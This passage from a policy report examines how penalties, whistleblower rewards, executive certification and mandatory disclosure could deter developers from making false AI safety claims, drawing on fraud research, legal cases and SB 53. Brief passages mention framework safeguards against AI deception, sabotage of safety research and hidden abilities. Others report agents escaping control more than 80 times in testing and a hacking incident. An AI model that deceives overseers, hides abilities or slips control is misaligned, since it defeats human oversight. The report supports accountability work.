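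With a one-in-three chance of detection and losses as large as Karpoff and his colleagues found, companies should expect to lose money by publishing false accounts, but many still publish them. One likely reason is that managers decide whether to lie, while shareholders bear most of the loss. A manager who collects a bonus this year and leaves before the lie is discovered can profit even if the company does not.

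In an earlier paper, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales traced who had exposed 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17%, the media and industry regulators 13% each, auditors 10%, and the securities regulator only 7%. In 82% of the cases where the employee's name was known, the employee said they were fired, left under pressure or lost responsibilities.

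Detection could be harder in frontier AI. A company with false accounts may eventually run out of cash, while a false test score can stay hidden as long as nothing goes wrong. Outsiders can test a released model and might notice that it is better at hacking than Dunmore claimed, but they cannot test a model that Dunmore uses only internally.

### False claims about cybersecurity

The closest legal precedent may be the federal False Claims Act, which penalises companies that obtain government money by deception. A person with inside knowledge can sue on the government's behalf and usually receives 15% to 30% of what it recovers. Since 2021 the US Department of Justice has made a particular effort to use the act against false claims about cybersecurity. Whistleblowers started all four of these cases:

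| Company and year of settlement | Allegation | Settlement | Whistleblower's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne, 2022 | Misrepresented its compliance with security rules in federal contracts | $9 million | $2.61 million |
| MORSECORP, 2025 | Left a false security score in a defence database | $4.6 million | $851,000 |
| Raytheon and Nightwing, 2025 | Failed to apply required controls to a system used for defence work | $8.4 million | $1.5 million |
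| Illumina, 2025 | Claimed that gene-sequencing software met ISO and NIST standards when it did not | $9.8 million | $1.9 million |

MORSECORP's case resembles leaving a certificate online after the facts have changed. In January 2021 the company gave the Defense Department a score of 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. In July 2022 an outside consultant told it that the correct score was −142. The company did not update the database until June 2023, three months after it received a government subpoena.

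The settlements show that insiders can expose a false technical claim when they have protection and a share of the proceeds. The settlements are weaker evidence of deterrence, because nobody knows how many contractors were tempted to lie and decided against it. The act also applies only to false claims for government money, so it would cover Dunmore's statements to a federal customer but not most of its public statements.

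### New York City's unenforced audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, forbids employers to use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias in the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. An employer that used an unaudited tool for a year could owe more than half a million dollars.

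Few employers seem to have complied. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Mika Muenster, Briana Vecchione and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to job applicants. The rest may have been acting legally, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools do, so outsiders can't tell whether an employer is exempt or ignoring the law.

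The New York State Comptroller then examined the city's enforcement in an audit published in December 2025. The city agency responsible had received only two complaints in about two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. Daily penalties had little effect when the agency relied on complaints and missed most of the potential cases at the companies it reviewed.

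The law concerns missing audits rather than false ones, and fines for a single employer are small. Frontier developers are also few enough for an attorney general to watch each one. But officials would have the same difficulty if a law let a developer decide what its own promises meant.

### The record since SB 53 took effect

No published study measures whether penalties deter false statements about AI safety. SB 53 has applied only since January 2026, and California does not appear to have sought a penalty under it as of early December.

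The first prominent allegation came in February from the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies. It claimed that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and its framework required special safeguards for such models to prevent behaviour such as deception, sabotage of safety research and hiding abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

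OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It accepted that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report. OpenAI read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if high cyber capability came with the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed the model lacked.

The public evidence does not settle who was right, but the dispute shows how hard it can be to prove that a developer made a false statement about complying with a promise it wrote itself. An attorney general would have to establish what an unclear sentence required, and then overcome the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A more precise framework would have made OpenAI easier to challenge.

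California's largest case so far relies on older law. On 16 November Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes claims that the company violated the state's ban on "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices and created a public nuisance. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta called OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive. He asked the court to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the practices. Neither article mentions a claim under SB 53.

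Giving up profits could matter more than a fine, as the right-hand column of the earlier table suggests. Bonta may also have preferred consumer law because it does not require him to connect each statement to a catastrophic risk. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single it out for a challenge every major AI lab had identified, and that its efforts to address it had been extensive and transparent. No court has ruled on the allegations.

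The lawsuit also illustrates how little officials may know. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the complaint as saying that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If that is accurate, even a formal investigation after a famous incident may not reveal everything a developer knows.

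OpenAI may not have had to report most of these events under SB 53, which covers loss of control only when it causes death or injury. The U.S. House bill drops that condition, so a developer would have to report any loss of control of a frontier model within 72 hours. A regulator could then compare these reports with the developer's public claims without first opening an investigation.

Other states have also used consumer law against misleading claims about safety. Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) report in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* that eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while its design exposed children and other vulnerable users to serious risks. Those cases concern ordinary consumers more than catastrophic risk, but they suggest that a developer that exaggerates its safety now faces a real chance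 of a lawsuit, even if the frontier AI laws remain unused.

Enforcement may improve as officials gain expertise. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) reports that Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". Hiring a few specialists who can read test logs might be an easier way to raise the chance of detection than changing the law.

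### Penalties can make companies vaguer

Instead of telling the truth or lying, Dunmore could make its threshold vaguer. Before testing its next model, it could replace the threshold of 15 tasks in its framework with "a significant increase in cyber capability", then release the model and say that, in its judgement, the increase was not significant. The state laws allow such a change if Dunmore publishes its reasons, and an outsider would struggle to prove the later statement false.

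Suppose that, compared with telling the truth, lying is worth $10 million to Dunmore and being vague is worth only $7 million, because a few customers insist on details. Dunmore lies if the expected penalty for lying is below $3 million and is vague if it is above that. Raising the penalty further does not make Dunmore tell the public the score, because a company that says nothing definite has almost no chance of being penalised for falsehood.

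Listed companies seem to respond to the fear of lawsuits in this way. *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk, 2009) followed companies through 827 lawsuits over their disclosures. The companies gave investors less information afterwards, and the study found no sign that the remaining disclosures had improved. *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure* (Thomas Bourveau, Yun Lou and Rencheng Wang, 2018) studied US states that, at different times, had made one type of shareholder lawsuit harder to bring. Companies there published more forecasts and longer discussions of their results after the change.

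However, Joel Houston, Chen Lin, Sibo Liu and Lai Wei found in *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure* (2019) that companies issued fewer forecasts after a court decision made securities fraud suits harder to bring. Managers sometimes publish bad news early because they fear investors will sue them for hiding it. The effect of a penalty may therefore depend on whether silence is also risky. The state AI laws punish misleading statements much more clearly than they punish silence, so they probably push developers towards saying less.

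Vague safety statements also have disadvantages for developers. A customer choosing between two models may trust the one with specific test results, and an insurer may charge more for a risk it cannot measure.

### Larger fines and rewards for insiders

The simplest reform is to scale fines to revenue, as the EU does. For a company with revenue of $65 billion, the EU's 3% maximum for providers of general-purpose models would be $1.95 billion. That would deter a lie worth $10 million to the company even if the chance of detection were about 0.5%. A large company's lie is usually worth more than $10 million, which is the main argument for a fine that grows with the company.

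Maximum fines can overstate what a developer is likely to pay, because regulators rarely impose them and courts can reduce them. A potential fine of billions also gives the developer's lawyers a stronger reason to remove every definite promise from its framework. Scaling fines works best for statements the developer must make, such as the result of a required test.

Rewards for whistleblowers raise the chance of detection instead. In the study of 216 frauds, employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where the False Claims Act often lets them share in the money recovered, but only 14% in industries where the Act seldom applies. Healthcare differs in other ways too, so rewards may not explain the whole gap, but the gap is large and the cybersecurity settlements fit the same pattern.

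Some of the frontier AI laws protect whistleblowers, but none offers them rewards. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that the Illinois act copied California's whistleblower protections and that New York's RAISE Act lacks them. According to Latham & Watkins, the Illinois protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer at Dunmore who saw the altered score but worked on an unrelated product might not be covered. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and give the person who used it monthly updates on the investigation.

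Paying whistleblowers a share of the fine would require larger fines. The US securities regulator pays them 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases above $1 million. Under SB 53's $1 million cap, 30% would be at most $300,000, which might not persuade a well-paid engineer to risk her career and her shares in the company. A legislature could instead pay a fixed reward from a fund. It would also need rules for weak or malicious reports, since a false accusation could expose trade secrets and occupy investigators for months.

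Outside checks can raise the chance of detecting false statements without relying on an insider to come forward. Under New York's S10373, a verifier would compare a developer's public statements with its records every year. Random re-checks made a large difference among pollution auditors in Gujarat.

### Making executives sign

If managers lie because the company pays the penalty, lawmakers could hold a senior person personally responsible for the statement. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company to certify its financial reports. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The maximum rises to 20 years and $5 million if the executive does so wilfully.

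Researchers have struggled to isolate the effect of the signature. In summer 2002 the US securities regulator ordered the heads of almost 1,000 large companies to swear that their recent accounts were accurate. Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem found no unusual movement in share prices around these certifications in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (2007). But Hsihui Chang and colleagues found that investors responded favourably when companies certified in *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006). Both studies measured investors' reactions, which are an indirect sign of whether executives became more honest.

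Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys studied company accounts in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (2008) and found that manipulation through accounting estimates grew from 1987 until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, then fell. But companies increasingly met their profit targets through business decisions, such as cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward, which were usually legal and harder to challenge. The act changed many things at once, and the publicity around Enron may itself have frightened executives, so the fall cannot be credited to certification alone.

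Convictions can also be hard to obtain. Richard Scrushy of the healthcare company HealthSouth was the first chief executive charged under the certification rule. A jury acquitted him in 2005, although all five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty.

A similar signature could still be useful at Dunmore. The chief executive would probably refuse to sign the transparency report until the head of testing had confirmed the score in writing. That record would make it harder for anyone to claim ignorance. Lawmakers could limit prison to deliberate lies and use fines or a ban from office for recklessness. Without that limit, good people might decline the job or insist on statements too cautious to be informative.

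### Making developers publish the score

Larger fines, rewards and signatures all make lying less attractive, but none of them prevents Dunmore from being vague. For that, a law has to say what a disclosure must contain. It could require a developer to publish:

- the exact version of the model it tested, and the date;
- the number of tasks in each test and the number the model completed;
- the threshold in force at the time, and any change since the previous model;
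- whether the testers switched off the safeguards, and how much computing power they used;
- any serious disagreement among the developer's own experts.

Dunmore would then have to print 18, print a false number, or leave the space blank. A blank space would be an obvious breach, and an auditor could check a printed number against the test logs. Dunmore would no longer have the $7 million option, and a large enough expected penalty would make printing 18 its best choice.

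Developers would need to redact details that would help an attacker or a competitor, and a regulator would need to see the full version. Minimum content requirements also cover only the questions their drafters thought of. The water-treatment capability in the earlier example would go unreported because nobody had tested for it. Dunmore could also choose easy hacking tasks and report the results honestly, unless the regulator set the difficulty as well.
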